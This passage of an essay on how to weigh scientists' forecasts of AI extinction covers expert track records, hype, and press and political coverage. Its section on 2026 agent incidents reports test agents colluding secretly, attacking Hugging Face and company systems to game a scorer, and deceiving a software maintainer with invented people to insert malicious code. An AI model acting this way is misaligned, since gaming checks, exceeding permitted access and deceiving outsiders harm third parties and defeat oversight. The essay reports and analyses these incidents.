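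Narayanan and Kapoor reply to critics partly by explaining that they call AI "normal" to contrast their view with a rival worldview, in which AI becomes superintelligent and escapes human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems obviously true to the people who hold it. Many people embraced their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 proved disappointing in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because one product should not change anybody's view of where the technology is going, a standard that would also apply to one impressive model.

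This answers critics who argue from a single launch, but not the objection that slow adoption restrains only those who need permission. Criminals can use AI without a regulator's approval, and an AI can break into a computer whose owner has not adopted it. The essay responds that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find flaws in their software. That helps only if they find and repair the flaws before attackers find them, and slow adoption hinders defenders too.

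An AI company can also use a new model on its own computers before releasing it to customers. The trouble in July 2026 started during this kind of internal use.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also compromised parts of the company's own research systems.

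The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat and to make the cheating look legitimate. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

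Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

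LeCun's view that the OpenAI agents did exactly what people had asked is hard to reconcile with these findings. OpenAI itself describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. LeCun's criticism of weak containment is better supported. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also objects to the label "rogue AI" and wants people to distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. This point applies even more strongly to AISI's incident, because AISI had given its agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, its instructions also led the agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

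The incidents are the best evidence so far that a system can deceive and intrude without wanting power. AISI says nobody instructed its agent to deceive and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The OpenAI agents collected login details and shared equipment because these were useful, as step 4 of the reasoning about subgoals predicts.

However, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information about the scorer for the others. This fits the idea that survival is only a means to an end, and it counts against the expectation that every capable system will resist being switched off. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to fool an automatic scorer.

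The agents were nowhere near able to cause extinction, judging by RAND's list. The middle column of this table lists the less demanding requirements for taking control.

| What extinction would require | Would loss of control require it? | Did the agents of 2026 show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of killing everyone | No | No, they were trying to complete tests |
| Control of key physical systems | Some, or control of the people who run them | No, they reached only computer systems |
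| Ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough | Probably | They tried, and a maintainer refused |
| Ability to run without human maintainers | No, if people kept working | No, they ran on other people's machines |

This evidence does not justify predicting an AI takeover from behavior in a test. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its score has shown that it will exceed its instructions, but the score is a narrow goal, and activity on the agents' message board fell sharply after many of their runs ended. AISI is also unsure when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and how much of the situation it thought was fictional. An agent that believes it is playing a game may behave differently when it knows the situation is real.

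The incidents gave less support to the argument from slow adoption. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so slow adoption could not have delayed the attack. AISI now warns that harm may come from capable agents inside research settings as well as from people who misuse public models. The case for resilience held up better, since a careful maintainer and ordinary security habits stopped the worst of what AISI's agent attempted. AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

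The investigations have gaps. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. The team looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July, although Greenblatt notes that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. No one yet knows how training produced agents that would behave like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones examined, ideally by independent researchers, to find the "motives" behind them and where those came from.

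## How much weight a scientist's assurance deserves

Most people cannot check whether AI will soon be smarter than humans, so they have to decide how far to trust scientists' answers. An assurance like "not in my lifetime" requires three skills, and few people are good at even two of them. The scientist has to know how AI systems work, judge what they could do in a world with laboratories, armies and power grids, and forecast when they will be able to do it.

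### What each kind of expert knows

A geneticist such as Sir Paul Nurse knows something about what AI could do in biology. He knows how often an experiment that ought to work fails, and how far a design on a screen is from a living organism. If he said that AI would not help anyone make a virus that killed everybody, people should listen, although a virologist would know more. But his knowledge of how fast AI models will improve is that of a well-informed user. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) write in *How We're Predicting AI* that physicists, mathematicians and historians are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however brilliant in their own field.

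That is a little unfair to the mathematicians who wrote to Nurse, since they can judge for themselves how well the models reason. But that gives them no evidence about when a model might be able to start an epidemic.

Machine-learning researchers know how companies train the models and which weaknesses are easy to repair. But nobody fully understands why the models behave as they do, and training them teaches little about how governments or power companies would respond to an attack. The best researchers also disagree, so citing Yann LeCun's doubts cannot settle the matter when Geoffrey Hinton takes the threat seriously. Their opinions still deserve some weight, since two doctors who disagree about a hard case both know more than the patient does. Armstrong and Sotala go too far when they argue that if equally qualified experts reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions cannot come from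 their expertise and outsiders should discount them.

Superforecasters usually have no special knowledge of AI, but they have practised turning vague expectations into probabilities.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known research on forecasting skill. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no more accurate about their own subject than well-read experts from other fields, and famous experts were less accurate than obscure ones. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory. In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified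 "superforecasters", who outperformed other forecasters year after year.

A scientist who has argued for decades that neural networks must fail, or must succeed, resembles the worst forecasters in Tetlock's study. But Tetlock tested predictions about elections, wars and economies. People are right to trust an engineer who says a bridge will hold, because she has seen what happened to many earlier bridges.

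Armstrong and Sotala use research on expert judgement to explain the difference. Experts do well when a task is repetitive and can be broken into parts, when they agree about what they are looking at and, above all, when they quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. The event will happen only once, and most people who give a date learn nothing about their accuracy for decades.

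They also distinguish progress that needs only hard work and money, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new insight. Mathematicians rarely say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, because they know how hard it is to guess. This is a problem for scientists who think AGI is decades away because it needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Their confidence that an idea is missing should make them less confident about when someone will have it.

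No group of forecasters makes up for the others' weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups, judges none especially reliable, and concludes that their forecasts neither rule out AGI arriving soon nor establish that it will.

### Rutherford, Newcomb and the danger of saying never

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, knew as much about it as anyone alive when he spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. He recalled that Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible in the same city in 1907. According to a report in *The Times*, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford then made the famous mistake of saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

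Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but so few hit that the process used more energy than it produced. Backreaction compares this to making antimatter at CERN and burning it as fuel, and calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context. But in his native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, and did not mention protons. Rutherford may have meant it that broadly, however. According to his biographer, he told the same meeting that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to be commercially useful.

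Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that he thought about it while walking around the city and found the answer at a traffic light on Southampton Row. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two would release four, and after 80 such steps there would be about a million billion billion. The inefficiency of getting energy from a single collision would then no longer matter. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard dated the story to 12 September in one version and early October in another, so we don't know whether the refutation took him hours or weeks.

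Leo Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He wrongly suspected beryllium because physicists had published an incorrect mass for helium. He could interest hardly anyone in the idea of a chain reaction. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the first controlled chain reaction to 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

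Rutherford's premise about protons was correct, but he wrongly inferred that because one method would not work, nobody would find one that did. The same inference is the weakest step in the argument that dangerous AI is decades away. Rutherford died in October 1937, so he would have been right to say "not in my lifetime", but that would have been no comfort to the people of Hiroshima, where an atomic bomb was dropped less than eight years later.

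Rutherford may not even have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy and played down the prospect for as long as he could because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. A hidden motive is hard to establish from public denials, but Rutherford had certainly feared the consequences. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he worried that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, listeners who trusted Rutherford's assurance because he was an expert would have come away believing the opposite of what he thought.

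People who warn about AI often cite this history. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!", then called it a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant 10%. It asks what physical argument could have produced that figure, which is a fair question. But the bomb did not prove Fermi wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, and he took the possibility seriously enough to build the reactor of 1942.

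Simon Newcomb, the most famous American astronomer of his day, wrote that he considered it proved, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. In *The Independent* of 22 October 1903, he pointed out that an aeroplane stays up only while it moves, and asked how the pilot could land without wrecking it. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's claim.

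Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. He began *Is the Airship Coming?* by saying that the answer depended on whether people would make the necessary scientific discoveries. In an article of October 1903, he even allowed that the twentieth century would quite likely see people fly between continents faster than a bird, according to the quotations collected by Today in Science History. But he said flight needed some new force of nature, and the Wrights flew with wood, cloth and a petrol engine. Today's equivalent would be a scientist who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough when it needs only better engineering.

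### Promises that came too early

Experts on AI have erred just as badly in the other direction. Herbert Simon, who helped found the field and later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no standing in the field, argued in the 1960s that its early successes would not lead to general intelligence, and for decades he looked right.

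In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading images, which computers did become very good at. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes, and hospitals change slowly. Hinton knew how the technology worked but misjudged its effect on a profession. His estimates of extinction also depend on a judgement about the world, although a hostile AI system would not need institutions to approve its use.

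Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* examines five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI and the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began. Its general lessons are that experts are overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

### Why famous mistakes prove little

A person who fears AI can cite Rutherford and leave out Simon, and a person who doesn't can do the reverse. Neither story shows how often eminent scientists are wrong, because people remember the forecasts that failed spectacularly and forget the ones that came true. Suppose eminent scientists dismissed 1,000 technologies in the twentieth century and were right about 950 of them. Someone who read only about the other 50 would conclude that scientists are bad at forecasting, although they were right 95% of the time.

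Websites now do the same for AI. Boys Who Cried AI lists predictions with target dates by people such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and explains why the expired ones were wrong. Judging by the site's name, its anonymous compiler wasn't looking for predictions that came true.

Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome is better, but the results still depend on whose forecasts are collected. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly exercise, scored predictions about 2025 made over the previous few years and found that most had overestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have mostly underestimated it. Both findings can be correct, because the yearly exercise includes whatever predictions its compiler happens to find, and people who publish predictions about AI are often enthusiasts.

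### The study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to use a count of predictions instead of anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates were scattered across the whole century, and experts often differed by fifty years.

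The study's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not classify people as experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person had arrived at a date. One possible entry, "expert authority", covered both experts relying on intuition and laypeople relying on experts. Several people, including Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, this time by the forecasters' actual backgrounds.

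| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because expecting it soon made them more likely to work on it. Many forecasters favoured dates ten to twenty-five years ahead, which are near enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon.

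The study also tested whether people expect AI to arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. He had heard that the computer scientist Pattie Maes once collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Nobody kept her data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

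Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for the people behind 55 predictions. Only 12 of these predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine would have fallen in that range by chance. AI Impacts used a later version of the data to check whether older people predicted shorter waits. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a man of 70 would expect it in about ten years and a woman of 30 in about fifty. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically nothing. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence the dates, although it may do so for technologies that would save people from dying.

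The law concerns people who look forward to AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who dread it predict that it will arrive just after their own deaths. But if age doesn't affect how long people expect AI to take, it must affect whether they can say "not in my lifetime". If a researcher of 40 and one of 77 both expect AGI in twenty years, probably only the older one can say this. Expecting AI to arrive after one's own death was never unusual. In an informal count of predictions by 46 people, one from each, 27 of the dates fell after the forecaster's death, assuming that everyone would live to 80. The count somewhat exaggerates the share of such predictions, because it included people of unknown age only if their dates were distant enough.

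### Whether talk of extinction is hype

A speaker's interests matter as well as his knowledge. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of dangerous AI within ten years, and a respected scientist tells her there is nothing to worry about. How far her estimate should fall depends on how often such scientists would say the same if the danger were real. Suppose they give this assurance 90% of the time when no danger is coming. If they would also give it 60% of the time when danger is coming, her estimate should fall to about 14%. If they would give it only 20% of the time, it should fall to about 5%. If their employers' interests would lead them to give it 90% of the time whether or not danger is coming, it should stay at 20%.

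The same test applies to warnings, and many critics think AI companies would warn of extinction whether or not it was likely. The charge is at least as old as the statement of May 2023. In RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, Matthew Warren, who directs the Australian university's cybersecurity centre, called the statement "all hype". His colleague Matt Duckham said that the technology was "just statistical models of word frequencies" and expected the signatories to be embarrassed by the statement later. His description fits current AI poorly, and two of the signatories, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, don't seem embarrassed.

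The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. On that view, technologists who warn that AI is dangerous are also boasting about their own brilliance. Ball shares Emily Bender's objection to how the debate is framed, and adds that politicians and journalists are badly equipped to question what technologists tell them. But he also complains that the warnings are nothing new, citing Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking. Neither was selling AI, so the industry can hardly have invented the warnings, even if it now profits from them.

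People sometimes cite the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany et al., 2026) on this question. Sixteen academics drafted it after a conference at Leiden University, and their relations to AI were "extremely varied", according to Silicon Reckoner (2026), a blog that followed the drafting. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. More than 150 professors backed it when it appeared on 2 June (Geo News, 2026), and its *Signatories* page had 4,440 names by July.

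The declaration advises governments, "Don't believe the hype," because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It objects to companies announcing mathematical results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can examine them, and to treating success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. It explains that companies favor mathematics because it gives models almost unlimited practice and because they assume the skill will carry over to other subjects. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the drafters, told AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment in "a competition to the death".

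The declaration criticizes exaggerated claims about AI's abilities but never mentions extinction. The criticism bears on extinction only indirectly, since a weaker model is usually less dangerous. The declaration also describes the technology as it stood in May, more than three months before the mathematicians wrote to Nurse. Even if a company has every reason to exaggerate, its claims may still be true.

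Stuart Russell gave NDTV three replies to the charge that warnings about AI are hype. Alan Turing gave his warning in 1951, when there were no technology companies whose shares he could promote. Sam Altman warned of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed. More than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies have signed a letter saying that the technology poses an enormous risk to humanity.

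Turing's warning is good evidence that the industry didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't explain why a company repeats it today. Altman is a weaker example than Russell suggests. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015 with the stated aim of developing AI safely, and a warning about unsafe AI is useful to someone with that plan. The 1,000 researchers are harder to dismiss, because many presumably own shares in their employers, which strict regulation could make less valuable. They may still overrate the importance of their own work, as people in every profession do.

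The most convincing warnings come from people who gain nothing by speaking out or give something up to do it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, as Ball acknowledges. Bengio is a university professor, and the mathematicians' letter excluded people who had worked with the industry. They could all still be wrong, but the suspicion that they only want to raise a share price is a poor reason to ignore them.

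### What the sceptics have to gain

Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit from scientists' reassurance as much as companies that want to look powerful benefit from their alarm. Jensen Huang, who says Hinton's figure is not grounded in science, runs the company that sells most of the chips AI companies buy. Mark Zuckerberg, who disagrees with the call to slow down, runs a company that builds AI. LeCun runs a company whose approach will look more attractive to investors if they believe that large language models are a dead end. Andrew Ng was chief scientist of Baidu when he repeated his comparison with overpopulation on Mars.

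Academics have professional stakes in this question. Gary Marcus has argued against neural networks since the 1990s and would find it painful to be wrong now. Researchers who study bias or misinformation compete for attention and funding with those who study extinction, so both groups have a stake. Mathematicians stand to lose prestige if machines solve the kinds of problems that mathematicians have built careers on solving. Timothy Nguyen, who works for Google DeepMind, makes this point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He was answering a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, who objected to what AI companies are doing to their subject. Nguyen thinks their objections "will not age well".

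Disqualifying everyone with a stake would leave almost nobody to ask, and many of those left would know little about AI. It makes more sense to discount the bare opinion of someone with a stake and examine his reasons, which are as good or bad as they would be from anyone else. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and asking whether it is still convincing. LeCun's argument that a system needs a model of the physical world would be just as interesting from the archbishop, but "not in my lifetime" comes with no argument, so from him it would show only that he was not worried.

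## How the press, politicians and the public respond

Most people learn what scientists think about AI from short quotes chosen by reporters or politicians. In the autumn of 2026, many of those quotes came from people at AI companies who feared what they were building. The opposing quotes often came from executives and politicians, who mostly objected to slowing AI down and said little about whether it could end humanity.

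### From Coxon's resignation to the King's principles

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

Journalists soon confused the two claims. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quoted Coxon correctly, but the headline more than doubled his deadline, because the decade had little over four years left. Times Higher Education attributed to Coxon a 10% chance by the end of the decade, which seems to combine his date with Hubinger's number. This is much more alarming than Hubinger's own estimate, because if the risk is the same every year, 10% by the end of 2030 amounts to about 22% over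 ten years.

Williamson quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Alex Turner, who had all worked at AI companies, but nobody who doubted them. When Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure of 10% "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god," according to Prospect. Her reaction was understandable, but viewers would have learned more if she had asked what the figure was based on.

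Some of the doubt that week came from people arguing about policy. Timandra Harkness questioned the extinction scenario in UnHerd while arguing against a bill to ban superintelligence. She called attempts to prevent its development futile and wanted laws for particular uses of AI instead. She noted that Britain's medicines regulator had called that day for better regulation of the AI products doctors use to take notes and analyse scans. Gary Marcus, by contrast, answered Coxon as a scientist, in a separate article of his own.

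On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down deliberately, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports dissent from President Trump, who dismissed the idea, and Jensen Huang, who said each company was responsible for releasing its products safely. Channel 4 News also reported that Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suspected a plot to squash smaller AI companies. All four objected to the slowdown, and someone could share their objections and still think Hubinger's estimate too low.

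On 17 September, King Charles met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland. He told them that the technology's creators were warning that it might develop "darker capacities - perhaps even to take life", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles warns AI leaders of existential risks*. He then described "existential dangers" from AI "falling into the wrong hands", that is, from misuse. A scientist who thought a machine takeover was a century away could have agreed with him, but a reader who saw only "existential dangers" in a headline might well have imagined machines escaping human control.

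Huang also spoke at the meeting. Channel 4 News quoted him saying companies should hold back a product not safe enough to release and "keep engineering…", then cut him off and remarked that he made AI sound like a dishwasher. The joke is fair, but the excerpt omits his case against a coordinated pause, which Gioino at least summarised.

The executives' discussions continued in private and led to ten principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, published on 4 December. Under the principles, developers should address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", and humans should always remain in control because the "stakes are ultimate", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles also describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense, according to ABP Live's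 *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’*. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or whether to slow it down, can endorse all of this. The principles are easier to endorse because they do not prescribe any system of regulation, as The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) notes.

Reporters shortened the statements of worried people too. LBC included Demis Hassabis's remark about needing time to get the science right, but left out what he said next. ABC News reported that he went on to say the time available was getting shorter and safety research needed ten times the resources and talent. The outside academic in ABC's report, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, talked about why executives accept invitations to Buckingham Palace, and his quoted remarks don't include any views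 on extinction.

### How politicians use alarm and doubt

Trump gave the bluntest dismissal, saying that predictions of AI killing people "won't happen", according to the tabloid RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). He also argued that the country that wins the AI race will have a major advantage. RadarOnline gives neither the date of his remarks nor the question he was answering. Taken literally, his statement goes further than the views of some scientists who doubt extinction, such as Marcus, who expects AI to cause deaths.

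In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, the day before Coxon's warning made the news. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach.

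According to UnHerd, Sobel claimed that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10–25%. That range matches Amodei's 2023 estimate, but his estimate also included disasters that people would survive.

The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A system could meet that definition without being better than people at nearly everything, so a scientist who thinks AGI is decades away has not shown that the ban would be pointless. If he is right that nobody can build such a system for fifty years, the ban would restrict very little in the meantime. His doubts are a stronger argument against another part of the bill,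 which could affect companies straight away. It would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that might contribute to superintelligence.

MPs were due to debate the bill again on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was unlikely to get much further, because such bills rarely become law without government support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States.

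British supporters of a ban rely heavily on the authority of worried scientists. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, argues that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists building a technology say it threatens humanity's existence. He names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but not Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them. He also recalls that before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found it extraordinarily unlikely. He says today's AI scientists are telling us the opposite, but this overstates the parallel because nobody can do such a calculation for AI.

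Campaigners help to bring those warnings into Parliament. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI and the author of *Driven to Extinction* for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025). In January 2026, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its help with a speech in which he quoted the 2023 statement on extinction (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July, more than 125 lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat (Fortune, 2026). Campaigners on every subject help politicians with speeches, and this doesn't make the speeches wrong, but politicians who get their experts from a campaign are unlikely to hear from experts who disagree with it.

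Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, also cited an engineer who had recently left Anthropic when he called for binding rules before a Commons debate on 19 November. Lake's version of the warning was that superintelligent AI "could pose an existential threat within this decade" (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). This is milder than Coxon's warning that it could kill everyone. It is also vaguer, because it may mean only that the threat will begin this decade.

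Parliament has also used doubts about timing. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models. It judged that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years, and that they were highly likely not to within ten. It advised the government to keep watching for these risks, but not to be distracted from AI's opportunities and its more limited, immediate risks. Someone who accepted the 10% estimate that shocked Derbyshire could still agree with the committee's ten-year forecast.

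Other politicians call for action without deciding who is right. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote that the debate ranged from warnings about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in "either way", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He wanted a treaty. His argument is convincing for measures that would be sensible on either view, such as making companies report dangerous incidents. It is less convincing for a costly treaty on superintelligence, which would be hard to justify if the danger were only hype.

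Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, used alarm about AI to support building more of it at home. Asked by Times Radio whether the possibility of extinction worried him, he said he was "incredibly worried". He then said the long-term way to reduce the risks was to build the technology in Britain, "shaped by our values", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. Someone who shared his worry could easily conclude that Britain should build less AI.

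### Whether the coverage is fair

Some critics accuse journalists of false balance, because quoting one sceptic against one worried scientist makes opinion look evenly divided when most scientists are on one side. Others make the opposite complaint, that journalists let worried people frame the story. In Prospect, Philip Ball complains that reporters hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

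False balance is a well-documented problem in reporting on climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. If 97% of the relevant experts agree, an article that splits its space equally between the two views gives the other 3% about 17 times their share.

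Opinion among AI researchers is much more spread out. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. A programme that interviews one person from each extreme therefore draws half its guests from each group, though each makes up only a quarter of respondents. Two respondents picked at random would include one from each extreme only one time in eight. Such a programme also leaves out the half in the middle, who think the risk is small but not negligible.

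By that standard, Ball is right about reports that quote only worried insiders. But a programme that only set LeCun against Hinton would also mislead its audience. Counting how many researchers hold each view isn't enough either, because some of the best arguments on both sides come from people outside machine learning.

Deadlines make it more likely that news reports will misrepresent scientists' views. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, Britain's Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, sent out *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. In it, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at Sheffield, said that AI posed many dangers to humanity but that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He also described inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airports. A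 reporter with room for only a few words would probably keep the denial, making Sharkey sound much less worried about AI than he was.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

In October, Alex Turner said AI companies that deny the danger are acting like the tobacco and oil industries. "Big tobacco lied about lung cancer. Big oil lied about climate change," he said, and now "part of big AI says these risks are fake", NDTV reports.

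This view has some merit, because AI companies have a lot of money at stake, they know things about their models that outsiders don't, and uncertainty helps anyone who wants to delay regulation. Tobacco companies only had to keep open the question of whether smoking was safe, and an executive at one of them wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In RUSI, Browne makes a similar accusation against the heads of AI companies, saying that they have acknowledged the risk of extinction many times but now prefer to obscure the issue.

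Doubting that AI will kill everyone differs from denying climate change or the harms of smoking, mainly because nobody has comparable evidence about human extinction from AI. By 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had compared the smoking habits of 709 lung cancer patients with those of 709 other patients, and larger studies soon confirmed the link between smoking and the disease. Climate scientists had temperature records and well-understood physics. By 1970 the link between smoking and cancer was an established result, whereas human extinction from AI is a forecast that many competent researchers reject.

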